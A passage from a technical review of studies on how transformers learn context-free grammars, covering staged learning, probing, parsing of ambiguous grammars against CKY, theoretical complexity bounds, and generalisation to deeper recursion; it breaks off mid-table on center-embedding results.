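In his November 2026 study of last-token prediction, Parley removed the labels and tested GPT-2-style transformers at f = 1/4. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols per level, and each nonterminal has two binary and sixteen ternary rules. The networks receive 128 new strings per step, or about 268 million over two million steps.

Parley measured the loss only on strings whose rules are all ternary, which have 27 tokens. These strings are the hardest, partly because they are rare. All 13 branchings are ternary in only about one in 8,000 strings, so each network trains on roughly 33,000 of them. For comparison, he trained other networks only on strings of this shape.

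The loss fell in stages, separated by plateaus whose heights can be calculated. Guessing among eight tokens gives a loss of ln 8, or 2.08 nats, the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms. The first improvement comes from the two tokens before the gap. If a network uses the fact that the last three tokens form a constituent, it can narrow the eight tokens to two equally likely candidates. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the first plateau of the networks trained on a fixed tree.

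A network trained on mixed shapes can't tell at first whether the last constituent has three tokens or two. Both cases are about equally likely, so it divides its probability between two candidates that would complete a triple and two that would complete a pair. In the test strings the correct token always completes a triple. With probability 3/4 it appears on that list alone and gets a probability of 1/4. With probability 1/4 it is also on the other list and gets 1/2. The expected loss is

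```
3/4 × ln 4 + 1/4 × ln 2  =  ln 2 + 0.75 × ln 2  ≈  1.21
```

The extra 0.52 nats is the cost of confusing two-way and three-way branchings, and the networks' first plateau lies close to the predicted height.

These values are approximations that assume a large vocabulary. With eight symbols, a context that occurs has more than two legal continuations on average, because the true token is always legal and each of the other seven is legal a quarter of the time. Parley's full expressions let this number vary, which raises the two losses to about 0.9 and 1.3. He still reports that the simple formula for mixed shapes agrees well with entropies measured on sampled grammars of this size.

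To resolve the ambiguity, the network must use the three tokens before the last constituent. If tokens 22 to 24 are a legal triple and the last three tokens can also form one, the last constituent is almost certainly ternary. Under the two-candidate approximation, the loss then falls to 0.69.

Reducing the loss further requires rules from the next level up. The symbols over tokens 19–21 and 22–24 narrow the parent of the last three tokens from eight possibilities to about two. Together, those two parents have 32 ternary rules, out of 512 possible triples, so each wrong token is legal only about 6 percent of the time. The average number of candidates drops to 1.4, for a loss of about 0.35. Applying the same reasoning to the top level of rules gives 1.3 candidates and a loss of about 0.26. For the mixed shapes, Parley also calculated the loss with a version of inside-outside that uses only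 the lower two levels of rules, and found almost the same value as for the fixed tree.

He then trained linear probes at four points in training, one per stage, to see which hidden symbols the network encoded:

| Stage | Training step probed | Approximate loss | Symbol that becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 1,024 | 1.21 | none of the three probed |
| 1b | 16,384 | 0.69 | the one over tokens 22–24 |
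| 2 | 262,144 | 0.35 | the one over tokens 19–21 |
| 3 | 2,097,152 | 0.26 | the one over tokens 1–9 |

In each case, the network needs the newly readable symbol for the improvement in its loss, which makes the match more convincing than probe accuracy alone. Still, Parley did not alter any of these symbols to see whether the predictions changed, and all the training runs used the same grammar.

The symbols over tokens 19–21 and 22–24 are at the same level and follow the same rules, yet the network learns to encode one well before the other. A learner that shared its rules across positions would learn both together. The delay is consistent with Cagnetta and colleagues' finding that transformers must relearn the same rules at greater distances.

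### Where the layers do the work

Parley found that in the fully trained six- and twelve-layer networks, probes can read the most abstract of the probed symbols, the one over tokens 1–9, by about the middle of the network. Probes at the last position, trained to predict the missing token, keep improving through the second half. He interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second half as the outside pass. The division is similar for strings of other shapes. Earlier in training, when the network relies only on the last few tokens, the layers after the first few add little.

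In networks trained on the fixed tree, by contrast, prediction improves from the first layer on, without a separate second half. With three layers for three levels of rules, the best prediction available from one level can be read out after the first layer, the best from two levels after the second, and the optimal prediction after the third.

Mixed shapes seem to require more than three layers. Parley could not get a three-layer network to the optimal loss on them, even after widening it to match the six-layer network's parameter count, training for about ten million steps, and trying various learning rates and weight decays. Three-layer networks easily reached the optimum on the fixed tree. He conjectures that three levels of rules require at least four layers, though failed training runs can't prove this. Six layers trained more reliably, and twelve brought no further gain.

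The difference probably arises because, when tree shapes vary, the network can't use a possible constituent near the end of the string until it has determined that the constituent belongs to the parse, and the evidence for that may lie in the first half of the string. When the tree shape is fixed, the network can start narrowing down the last token immediately.

Inside-outside would produce this layout, but a network that chose a single tree halfway through and then looked up which tokens could complete it would show much the same division. At f = 1/4, strings in this grammar nearly always have only one possible tree, so the two procedures would also make nearly the same predictions. The probe labels, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, come only from the true tree. Parley's results are therefore stronger evidence for the order in which the network gathers and uses information than for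 how it weighs competing parses.

### Stages or parallel learning

Schulz and colleagues report an apparently opposite finding. They plotted the KL divergence of small transformers separately for each subgrammar and found that the models improved on all the subgrammars together from the start of training. They note the contrast with Cagnetta and Wyart's stages and leave its explanation to later work.

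The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Parley | Schulz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | last token only | every token |
| Grammars | layered, random rules, locally ambiguous | hand-designed, often recursive, unambiguous |
| Constituent boundaries | hidden | usually marked by special tokens |
| Measure | loss on one token, probes for hidden symbols | divergence for each subgrammar |
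| Networks | 3 to 12 layers, 256 to 768 dimensions | 1 to 4 layers, 6 to 32 dimensions |

The boundary markers are probably the most important difference. In one of Schulz and colleagues' grammars, every string has three parts in a fixed order. One part has the form a a c b b, another is a short arithmetic expression, and the third is a run of x's. Each part begins and ends with its own marker, so a network can learn how long the runs of x's are without learning the other two parts, and it doesn't have to learn the parts in any particular order.

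Schulz and colleagues observe parallel learning even in a grammar with subgrammars nested four deep. But that grammar, too, marks each level with its own opening and closing tokens, so a network can tell where a constituent ends without having learned any of the rules inside it. In Parley's grammar, the only evidence that tokens 1 to 9 form a constituent is that they fit the rules of the two lower levels. The network must therefore learn those rules, at least approximately, before it can use the top-level rules.

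"Parallel" and "staged" also describe different things. Schulz and colleagues compare parts of a string, while Parley follows how much of the tree a network uses to predict a single token. Both can be true of the same network, since all its subgrammars could improve at once, each by drawing on gradually wider context. Averaging the loss over every position can also blend plateaus that occur at different times for different tokens into a smooth curve. A direct comparison would require training a next-token model on a layered grammar with hidden boundaries and plotting its loss separately for tokens that depend on different levels, which neither study did.

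The theorem that splits the loss over subgrammars is consistent with parallel learning but doesn't imply it. Schulz and colleagues add a condition that would guarantee it, which is that a training step that improves the network on one subgrammar never makes it worse on another. They believe their networks satisfy this condition because even small networks are large compared with such simple grammars, but they haven't tested it. Even under this condition, a network could learn one subgrammar almost perfectly while barely improving on another.

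### Teaching a subgrammar first

If networks don't master the simple parts of a grammar first on their own, training them on those parts first could make them do so. Schulz and colleagues trained transformers on a single subgrammar for some epochs (passes through the training data) and then on the full grammar. They compared these networks with others trained only on the full grammar for the same total number of epochs. Each group had 30 networks with different random starting weights.

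Two-layer networks tended to end with a lower divergence when they were trained on the subgrammar first, even though they spent less time on the full task. Four-layer networks did not benefit from starting with the subgrammar, and reached lower losses than two-layer networks either way. The networks retained what they had learned about the subgrammar whether it appeared at the beginning, middle or end of the full strings.

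Pretraining also made the attention outputs of independently trained networks more alike. Centered kernel alignment measures this similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing how two networks arrange the same tokens relative to one another. On a grammar resembling Python, 20 epochs of pretraining raised the average score between two-layer networks' attention outputs from 0.249 to 0.303, while the score for their feed-forward outputs fell slightly, from 0.535 to 0.511. Attention outputs in the pretrained networks also separated strings that contain only the subgrammar more clearly from strings without it. Pretraining therefore has a lasting effect on attention even in cases where it doesn't improve the final loss.

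Pretraining on masked-token prediction had a larger effect in Garnier-Brun and colleagues' experiments. Networks pretrained this way needed far fewer labelled strings to learn to name the root symbol, even when the experimenters froze the pretrained layers and trained only the final classifier. The frozen layers must therefore already have contained most of what the new task required. Masked prediction had taught these networks every level of the tree, whereas Schulz and colleagues' pretraining taught one part of the string.

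## Ambiguous grammars and the failure to reproduce CKY parses

A network trained to predict tokens never has to output a parse tree, so researchers can judge only indirectly whether it parses. To test parsing more directly, Khalighinejad and colleagues trained transformers on sentences paired with the trees that the CKY algorithm returns for them, then compared the networks' trees for new sentences with CKY's. The trees agreed closely when the grammar had little ambiguity but much less when it was highly ambiguous. They take this as a sign that the networks weren't carrying out anything like CKY, which is a reasonable inference for the networks they trained but applies poorly to networks that predict tokens.

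### A parser without a search

Neural parsers often use a transformer to score every span of a sentence and then run a version of CKY to find the tree with the highest total score. Khalighinejad and colleagues instead use a bidirectional transformer without the CKY search. For the span from token i to token j, a small classifier takes half of the hidden state at i and half of the one at j, and outputs a probability for each nonterminal and for "not a constituent". A sentence of n tokens becomes n(n+1)/2 separate classification problems, each with its own term in the training loss. For the random grammars, whose trees are binary, the parser keeps the n − 1 highest-scoring spans, since a binary tree over n tokens has n − 1 constituents longer than one token. It does not check whether their labels obey the grammar's rules.

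On treebanks, this shortcut reduces accuracy very little. Starting from the same pretrained BERT, the span classifier reaches an F1 of 95.6 on English, against 95.5 for a CKY-based parser by Kitaev and colleagues. It is half a point better on Korean, slightly worse on German and about a point and a half worse on Chinese. It also parses English about twice as fast. Pretraining doesn't explain the similar accuracy, because the two parsers are also within a point of each other when trained from scratch on English or Chinese.

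But a network can learn to reproduce linguists' annotations in a treebank without finding the highest-scoring tree under any grammar. Khalighinejad and colleagues therefore turned to random PCFGs, where the highest-scoring tree is well defined.

They used their three grammars, which have 100, 400 and 800 binary rules. They added training sentences until validation accuracy stopped improving, which took about 200,000 sentences of at most 30 words. They tested on 2,000 other sentences. The table gives the labelled F1 for each network. The number in parentheses is the gap in log probability between CKY's tree and the network's, averaged over the rule applications in a tree.

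| | 100 rules | 400 rules | 800 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree entropy | 0.35 | 3.99 | 9.74 |
| Plain transformer | 98.3 (0.04) | 87.9 (0.29) | 74.8 (0.45) |
| Shared layers | 98.6 (0.03) | 89.9 (0.19) | 79.9 (0.29) |
| Shared layers, copy gate | 99.0 (0.02) | 89.4 (0.21) | 78.6 (0.31) |
| Shared layers, gradient decoding | 99.1 (0.01) | 91.1 (0.17) | 81.8 (0.28) |

An average sentence has 18 words and so 17 constituents longer than a word. The plain transformer gets about four of these wrong per sentence on the hardest grammar, and one wrong in every three or four sentences on the easiest.

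### Why shared layers and gradients might help

The shared-layer networks use the same weights in every layer, so they apply one learned function repeatedly. CKY similarly looks up the same rules for spans of every length. An ordinary transformer would have to learn those rules separately in each layer that uses them. The copy gate, which lets a position pass its hidden state to the next layer unchanged, improves results little and slightly worsens them on the two harder grammars.

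Gradient decoding relies on the fact that a CKY parse can be read off the derivatives of the best tree's log probability with respect to the log score of each chart entry. If an entry belongs to the best tree, raising its log score by a tiny amount raises the tree's log probability by the same amount, so the derivative is 1. For any other entry, the best tree's log probability stays the same and the derivative is 0.

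Khalighinejad and colleagues imitate this with a transformer that computes a single number for the whole sentence from the average of its final hidden states. They take the gradient of that number with respect to the hidden states in every layer, average these gradients over layers, and give the span classifier the result instead of the hidden states. The gradient at a position depends on how that position combines with the rest of the sentence, as an outside probability does.

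The analogy is loose because nothing in training makes the number equal the log probability of the best tree. The gain could also come from the extra computation, since the network now runs backward as well as forward before labeling. With pretrained BERT, whose layers have different weights, gradient decoding lowers the English score by half a point.

### Ties, illegal rules and independent labels

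Some of the errors could be harmless, but ties and near-ties between trees can't account for the size of the gap. Two trees have exactly the same probability whenever they use the same rules in a different arrangement, as both trees for "aaa" do, and a network's F1 score drops if it returns the one that CKY didn't pick. A tie has a gap of zero, however, and a near-tie, in which a slightly inaccurate parser picks the runner-up, has a small one. A tree for 18 words applies 17 binary rules and 18 rules that produce words. If the average covers all 35, a gap of 0.45 adds up to 15.75, which makes the network's tree typically about seven million times less probable than CKY's. If it covers only the binary rules, the factor is about two thousand.

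A parser with the exact grammar could draw a tree at random, in proportion to its probability given the sentence. The average gap in log probability between its trees and the best ones can't exceed the tree entropy. For the 400-rule grammar, that limit is 3.99 per sentence, but the plain transformer's gap is at least 0.29 × 17, or 4.9. For the 100-rule grammar, the gap is at least 0.68 and the limit is 0.35. (If the entropies are in bits, the limits are even lower.) So on these two grammars, the plain transformer's trees are on average less probable than the randomly drawn ones. For the 800-rule grammar, the result depends on which rules the average includes.

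Illegal rules are a likely cause of the gap. The networks can output combinations of labels that the grammar forbids, which would make the gap infinite, so Khalighinejad and colleagues added 0.00001 to every rule's probability and rescaled. Replacing a rule of probability 0.01 with a forbidden one then adds about 6.9 to the gap. One or two forbidden rules per sentence would produce the whole gap on the hardest grammar, even if the rest of the tree were excellent. A smaller constant would have given a larger gap. The gap therefore rules out ties as the main explanation, but it is a poor measure of how far the networks are from the best legal tree.

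Independent labelling makes forbidden rules easy to produce. Suppose that a network has narrowed a sentence down to three trees:

```
S → X Y    probability of being the best tree: 0.4
S → W Z                                        0.3
S → V Z                                        0.3
```

When each part is considered separately, the most likely label is X for the left part, with probability 0.4, and Z for the right part, with probability 0.6. The parser therefore returns X and Z, although the grammar has no rule S → X Z.

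A network that computed CKY exactly would never have this problem, because the sentence determines the CKY tree and each correct label would have a probability near 1. So independent labelling can't be the original source of the errors, but it can turn mild uncertainty about the tree into an impossible tree. Running CKY on the network's span scores, as standard parsers do, and measuring how much F1 rises would show how often this happens, but the published comparison on random grammars doesn't include that test. Shared layers and gradient decoding together raise F1 by seven points on the hardest grammar while leaving the labels just as independent, so a good part of the shortfall must come from what the network computes before labelling.

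### Size and training

A lack of parameters is an unlikely cause, because the shared-layer transformer, with 11.1 million parameters, does better on all three grammars than the plain transformer, with 89.6 million.

Some of the plain transformer's errors came from how it was trained. When Khalighinejad and colleagues pretrained it to fill in masked words in 500,000 sentences from the 800-rule grammar, then trained it to parse, its F1 rose from 74.8 to 78.1. They report that pretraining helps in general, but F1 fell from 79.9 to 78.9 for the network with shared layers, and from 81.8 to 80.6 for the one that also used gradient decoding. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point may be noise.

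The check on data also has a weakness. A validation score that stops rising shows that a little more data doesn't help, but learning on these grammars can stall and then resume. When Parley trained networks to predict the last token of a string, the networks reached one plateau after about two million strings and had left it by 34 million. Those networks saw no trees, which makes their task slower to learn, so the comparison shows only that learning can continue after a plateau.

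The results support only the fairly narrow conclusion that these networks, trained in this way, do not compute the CKY parse of an ambiguous sentence. Khalighinejad and colleagues say that other architectures or losses might do much better.

### Why success on cfg3f is compatible with this

GPT-2 small with relative attention comes very close to the true distribution of cfg3f, a grammar designed to need dynamic programming. This may not conflict with the failure to reproduce CKY parses, because the two experiments differ in the kind of ambiguity, the task and the amount of training.

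The ambiguity of cfg3f is almost entirely local, so a parser that has read the complete string does not have to choose between similarly plausible trees. In the 800-rule grammar, many sentences still have hundreds of plausible trees after the last word.

When a sentence has many possible trees, small errors in their probabilities can change which tree ranks first but have little effect on sums over trees. Suppose two trees have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and a hidden token is an a under one and a b under the other. A network that gets the probabilities wrong by 0.02 picks the wrong tree and may lose most of its F1 on that sentence, but its prediction for the hidden token is wrong by only 0.02. Such near-ties become more common as a grammar becomes more ambiguous, so even a good approximation to the inside-outside algorithm would produce worse CKY parses. Falling F1 is therefore weak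 evidence against a chart-like computation. The large probability gaps are better evidence, subject to the doubts about forbidden rules.

Next-token prediction is yet another task, because it requires summing the probabilities of all trees for all possible completions of a prefix. *Prefix Parsing is Just Parsing* (2026) gives an algorithm that uses differentiation to compute the weights of all possible next tokens at once. In tests, it took only about 1.2 times as long as parsing the prefix alone. The tasks therefore differ less in the computation they need than in whether the network has to choose one tree.

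Khalighinejad and colleagues' 200,000 sentences also contain only about 3.6 million words, while Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network on 4.9 billion tokens, more than a thousand times as many. Trees are a more informative training signal than bare tokens, but they may not make up for a difference this large.

If the hard part is choosing a tree, networks should cope with global ambiguity in tasks that don't require them to produce one. GPT-2's success on the globally ambiguous cfg8 and cfg0 grammars is consistent with this. So is the result of Parley and colleagues, whose convolutional networks reached optimal loss when trained to predict the top symbol of strongly ambiguous strings. An optimal network in that task spreads its probability over the possible symbols rather than settling on one parse.

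Neither result fills the gap completely. Parley and colleagues ran no transformers on such grammars, and Parley's later study set f, the fraction of possible rules that are legal, to 1/4. He calculates that the tree's shape stays essentially unique up to about f = 3/8. The closest experiment to a fair rerun of the CKY test would train a transformer on tokens from a grammar with f well above 3/8 and compare the model's loss with the inside-outside optimum.

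### The best score a probe could reach

Global ambiguity also changes what a probe's score means. Khalighinejad and colleagues use CKY's output as the correct answer. The sentence determines that output, so a perfect score is possible. Probing studies usually use the tree that generated the string instead. When a string has several trees, nothing in it shows which one the sampler used, so no probe can reliably recover that tree from any network.

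The grammar determines how well a probe could do. For a given span, the inside-outside algorithm yields the probability of each label given the string, counting "not a constituent" as a label. The best possible guess is the most probable one, so

```
ceiling  =  average over test strings of  max  P(label | string)

label
```

In the "aaa" grammar, a string of four a's has five equally probable trees. It also has five spans of two or three tokens, each of which is a constituent in exactly two of the trees. A probe therefore achieves the highest possible accuracy, 60 percent, by predicting that none of these spans is a constituent. That prediction doesn't match any of the five trees, because each tree has two of the spans as constituents.

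A probe that ignored the hidden states and always answered "no" would also score 60 percent. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a network that has computed every span probability from one that has computed none, so the ceiling must be reported with a baseline. A probe that predicts probabilities is more useful than one that picks labels. The lowest cross-entropy it can achieve is the average entropy of the label given the string, which inside-outside also provides.

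Left-to-right networks need a different, usually lower ceiling, because the probabilities at position i must condition on only the first i tokens and sum over every possible continuation. Comparing such a network with the full-string ceiling would penalize it for errors that no predictor could avoid without seeing later tokens.

Researchers already compute limits of this kind for particular tasks, such as identifying the top symbol. *How transformers learn structured data* computes them for recovering hidden symbols on trees of a fixed shape. Among Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars, the correction would matter least for cfg3f and most for cfg8 and cfg0.

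A network can also fall short of the ceiling without having missed anything about the language, because ambiguity is a property of grammars and not of sets of strings. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives a simple illustration with two grammars that both generate every string of a's and b's:

```
S → a S  |  b S  |  (empty string)

S → S S  |  a  |  b        plus a separate rule for the empty string
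```

The upper grammar gives every string one tree, which always branches to the right, while the lower grammar gives a string of ten letters 4,862 trees. A network does not need to encode the lower grammar's trees to classify strings as valid or invalid.

### What ambiguity costs in theory

Recognition, the task of deciding whether a string belongs to a language, requires neither a best tree nor probabilities. Even so, in the best constructions known for transformers, ambiguity makes it much more expensive. Jerad and colleagues proved how much computation is enough for three classes of context-free languages. Their transformers repeat a block of layers more often as the string gets longer, and they append blank padding tokens to the string, whose hidden states serve as extra working memory. For a string of N tokens, the bounds are as follows, up to constant factors:

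| Class of languages | Repetitions | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All context-free languages | log N | N⁶ |
| Unambiguous | log² N | N³ |
| Unambiguous and linear | log N | N² |

A language is unambiguous if at least one grammar for it gives every string a single parse tree. It belongs in the last row if one such grammar also has at most one nonterminal on the right-hand side of each rule. The language of palindromes has a grammar like this.

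The logarithm in the top row comes from cutting trees in the middle instead of building them up one span length at a time. Every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the original size, so about log N rounds of cutting reduce it to single rules. A cut leaves one piece with a hole, much like the incomplete trees that outside probabilities describe. Four positions identify such a piece, two for its ends and two for the ends of the hole, so there are about N⁴ possible pieces. The right place to cut each piece isn't known in advance, so the network has to consider about N² places, which gives about N⁶ combinations.

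For unambiguous languages, the construction works upward from single tokens. In each round it draws a graph of the chart entries, with an arrow wherever one entry would follow from another given what the network has already established. Because no string has two trees, at most one path connects any two entries, so the network can check which new entries follow in about log N steps. About log N rounds complete the chart. The network needs space only for the roughly N³ combinations of a span and a cut. For 30 tokens, N³ is 27,000 and N⁶ is 729 million.

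All these bounds are proved for an idealized transformer. Its attention divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions, its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of N, and some of its heads can look ahead. A strictly left-to-right version needs another factor of N in each row. The claim that a fixed depth is not enough depends on the conjecture that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The bounds themselves are sufficient but not known to be necessary. Nobody has proved that ambiguous languages require more padding than unambiguous ones, so the difference between N⁶ and N³ is only known to be a difference between two constructions.

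Jerad and colleagues see their result as consistent with the trouble that Khalighinejad and colleagues' networks had with ambiguous grammars. The fit is loose, because the theorems describe how requirements grow with length, and those networks' inputs never exceeded 30 words. The theorems also concern languages rather than grammars, and an ambiguous grammar may generate an unambiguous language, as the grammar with S → S S does. In a summary for general readers, Jerad and colleagues extend the comparison to language models' skill with code, whose grammars are usually unambiguous, and their occasional trouble with ambiguous sentences, but code and conversation differ in far more than the number of parse trees. The shared-layer network is a closer match because, like the transformers in the theorems, it repeats one block of layers, though a fixed number of times.

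Jerad and colleagues' experiments don't test ambiguity, because all six tasks use unambiguous languages. They trained transformers to recognize these languages in three setups: with a fixed number of layers, with layers repeated a number of times that grows as log N, and with both this repetition and about N padding tokens. The best accuracy in five runs was 68, 67 and 72 percent respectively on palindromes, and 67, 75 and 75 percent on true Boolean formulas written with each operator after its operands. They had proved that log N repetitions without padding are enough to recognize those formulas perfectly, so training fell well short of what the architecture can do.

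## Recursion deeper than the training data

A recursive grammar sets no limit on how deeply its constituents can nest, but the strings in any training set nest only to some maximum depth. Researchers cannot use grammars like cfg3 to test what a network does beyond that depth, because no symbol in these grammars can contain itself. They instead use brackets, nested expressions and notoriously difficult center-embedded English sentences.

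### Length, depth and unfinished structure

The following grammar generates rows of bracketed groups:

```
S → G S
S → G
G → ( G )
G → [ G ]
G → x
```

An experimenter can lengthen a string without nesting it more deeply by adding groups, as in (x)[x](x)[x]. This string has twelve tokens but never more than one open bracket at a time, so the last two tokens always determine what may come next. The string ([([(x)])]) has eleven tokens and five levels of nesting. After the x, the five brackets must close in the reverse of the order in which they opened. With two types of bracket, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible closing sequences, and choosing the right one requires remembering all five opening brackets.

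English has a similar construction, called center embedding, in which one clause interrupts another. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) uses examples such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Adding another clause gives "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed", in which all three nouns come before the first verb. Unlike brackets, the verbs have no marking that shows which noun each one goes with.

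Nesting requires this kind of memory only if the outer phrase has to resume after the inner one ends. "The boy saw the dog that chased the cat that meowed" also puts clauses inside clauses, but each clause is complete, apart from its last noun phrase, before the next begins. Linguists call this right branching, and it makes a good control for center embedding. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) describes 50,000 matched pairs of center-embedded and right-branching sentences, built from the same nouns and verbs.

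### The nested-parentheses test

Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio's nested-bracket grammar has these rules:

```
L0 → ( L1 )    probability 0.7
L0 → L0 L0     probability 0.3
L1 → ( L1 )    probability 0.8
L1 → a         probability 0.2
```

A small transformer reached a very low average loss on this grammar. To look for errors that the average might hide, Schulz and colleagues compared its predictions with the true probabilities on two kinds of unusually long context. The shallow contexts repeat the group (a), and the deep ones open one bracket after another. The error stayed low as the shallow contexts grew longer, but rose as the deep ones got deeper.

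According to Schulz and colleagues, the correct next-token distribution is the same in all these contexts. Under the rules printed in the paper, this is true if the shallow contexts also end in an opening bracket. After a completed (a), the string could end, with a probability that falls from 0.7 after one such group toward 0.16 after many.

As a further control, they put one of three prefixes before the deep run of open brackets: six copies of (a), a nested group that had already closed, or an ungrammatical string. The three error curves were nearly identical and reached 0.16 to 0.17 at depth 200, so the choice of prefix made little difference, even when it was ungrammatical. The control is a weaker test of whether position matters, because the prefixes are only about 20 tokens long and barely shift the brackets within the network's 256-token window.

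Predicting the next token in the deep contexts requires no memory, because a network that used only the latest opening bracket would be right at every depth. Memory becomes necessary only after the network has read an `a` and some closing brackets, when it must determine whether any brackets are still open. The error therefore rises because earlier brackets influence a prediction that should not depend on them, not because the network fails to keep track of unfinished structure.

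### Rare strings

The rarity of deep strings in training does not seem to be enough to explain the network's difficulty with them, because the network handles shallow contexts of similar length that are even rarer. A sampled string starts with 200 opening brackets with a probability of 0.8¹⁹⁹, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, so the network almost certainly never saw one in training. The probability of 66 copies of (a) in a row is below 10⁻⁴⁶.

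Rarity can still be the cause if the error depends on how rare a combination of position and open brackets is, rather than how rare the exact string is. About one string in a thousand has twenty or more groups, and such a string typically runs past 200 tokens with most of its brackets already closed. The training data therefore includes some late positions with few open brackets, but none with hundreds. Adding deep strings to the training data, with everything else unchanged, would test this. If rarity is the cause, the error should fall at depths up to the new maximum and rise again beyond it.

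Other experiments fit this prediction. The two-layer networks of Sharma and colleagues matched distant brackets almost perfectly within their training limit of ten levels, even with hidden states of only 16 dimensions. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) reports results for an eight-layer transformer one level past its training limit. The network learned to evaluate nested list operations, such as taking the maximum of several digits, from 200,000 expressions with depths of one to five. It got 99.6 percent of new expressions right at depth five and 33.0 percent at depth six. Neither the scoring nor a shortage of layers seems to explain the drop. At both depths, the network had to write out the result of every operation, and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. It also had more layers than the expressions had levels.

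### Too few layers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and what theorists can prove this rules out depends on how they idealize attention. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven such theories with experiments. One assumes that each attention head reads exactly one position. Under this assumption, left-to-right transformers recognize exactly the star-free languages, which need only a finite memory and no periodic counting. The language of bracket strings is star-free if nesting depth has a fixed limit, however large, but not if depth is unlimited.

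Real attention averages over many positions, so it can also count. With one type of bracket, a network can keep a running balance of opening and closing brackets, which takes no more layers at depth 200 than at depth two. Longer strings require more precision, because one unclosed bracket among n tokens changes an average by only 1/n. *An Algebra of Transformers* (2026) contrasts this method with a construction for strings at most two levels deep. The construction first matches adjacent brackets, then matches each remaining bracket with the nearest unmatched one. Extending it to deeper strings would take another round of matching for each additional level.

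Evaluating nested expressions is harder than matching brackets. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision cannot evaluate Boolean expressions of every depth. But that doesn't mean a particular network will fail at six levels of nesting, or at 200.

He (2025), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, makes the more specific claim that each layer can resolve only one level. He trained GPT-2-style networks on Boolean expressions with at most five operators, and tested them on expressions whose depth and number of operators varied separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50:

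| Depth | 5 operators | 6 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 57 | 62 | 56 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 54 | 54 | 58 |
| 7 | – | – | 48 | 51 | 52 |

He reports that accuracy has an average correlation of −0.92 with depth and −0.21 with length, and concludes that depth is by far the greater obstacle. The correlations for length leave out expressions with five operators, the longest in the training data. Including them changes the correlation from −0.31 to −0.60 at depth four and from −0.18 to −0.50 at depth five. Most of the drop in accuracy from length comes with the first two operators beyond the training limit. After that, length makes little difference, while accuracy still falls with depth. At depth five, which did occur in training, two extra operators bring accuracy close to chance.

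To find out where the network evaluates an expression, He applied its output step to the hidden states of each of six layers. For an example of depth two, the correct answer had a probability of 0.89 after layer three. For examples of depths three, four and five, it became clearly dominant only at layer five. The deeper expressions therefore needed more layers than the shallowest one, but in these examples the number of layers didn't rise by one with each level of depth.

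Changing the number of layers is a more direct test, and its result contradicts He's explanation. Networks with four and eight layers differed in accuracy by at most one percentage point at every recursion depth up to ten. If each layer resolved one level of recursion, the eight-layer network should have stayed accurate for several levels after the four-layer network failed. The result fits better with a limit set by the training data.

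Networks that apply the same layers repeatedly can do better on deeper recursion. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports that one such network, trained on Boolean expressions with depths of one to eight, stayed above 90 percent accuracy at depth fourteen. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) reports that tiny networks of a similar kind generalized perfectly to longer nested expressions. The gain could come from the extra steps or, as with Khalighinejad and colleagues' shared layers, from reusing one learned rule. Comparing such a network with an ordinary one that has a separate layer for each repetition would distinguish these explanations.

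### Positions and training

Schulz and colleagues' networks use absolute positions. The vectors for late positions get little training, so the networks can be expected to work badly there. Altabaa and colleagues found that the choice of position encoding strongly affects whether a transformer can handle longer strings, and that different tasks need different encodings. He found the same on a simpler task, recognizing a part of an expression that is ready to be evaluated. On strings of length 20, counting positions from the right-hand end gave 99.9 percent accuracy, and ALiBi, which weakens attention with distance, gave 96 percent.

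In the nested-parentheses test, however, error is also low at late positions when the nesting is shallow. Position alone therefore can't explain the failure, though it could contribute when many brackets are open. Training the same network with several positional encodings would show how much position contributes.

The remaining possible explanation is that suitable weights exist but gradient descent doesn't find them. In the 2025 version of their paper, Schulz and colleagues conjecture that such weights exist for a transformer with two layers and two heads, at least up to some very high depth. They clearly exist for the contexts tested, because the network only has to ignore the earlier tokens. The failure on those contexts must therefore come from training, through either the data or the optimization.

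An experimenter could separate these two by starting with weights that work at every depth and continuing to train on ordinary samples. If the weights remained accurate, the solution would be stable but hard to find from a random start. If they drifted away, the training samples would constrain them too weakly to preserve the solution. Altabaa and colleagues met a clearer case of failed optimization in another task, deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones. Their transformers could not fit even the training data, so the failure was not due to a lack of longer examples. They also found that theoretical predictions that a task is hard are more reliable than predictions that it is easy, which often rest on a hand-built construction.

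### Center embedding in English

Early comparisons were unfavorable to transformers. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang and colleagues trained transformers and other networks on short strings and tested them on longer ones. On context-free tasks, only networks with an added memory, such as a stack, generalized well. *Language Models as Models of Language* reports that in an English study by Lakretz and colleagues the same year, GPT-2 XL handled short nested clauses almost perfectly, far better than older recurrent networks. When the researchers lengthened the inner dependency by three words, the model's accuracy fell below chance, while people had done better on similar sentences.

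Lampinen replied in 2024 that the comparison was unfair because the people, unlike the models, had received instructions and practice. With a few examples in the prompt, larger models did as well as people or better, even on harder sentences. The earlier result was therefore weak evidence of what the models could do once they knew the task.

Madhusudan and colleagues then asked whether correct answers come from syntax. They wrote 360 sentences with one to six embedded clauses, half plausible and half with the same structure but unlikely events, such as a mailman seating a waiter. They tested three models from 2025 without step-by-step reasoning. Average accuracy on questions about the sentences fell from about 80 percent with one embedded clause to between 24 and 52 percent with six.

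For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the simplest questions, about who did what to whom, gave these percentages:

| | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|
| One clause, direct answer | 99.2 | 95.4 |
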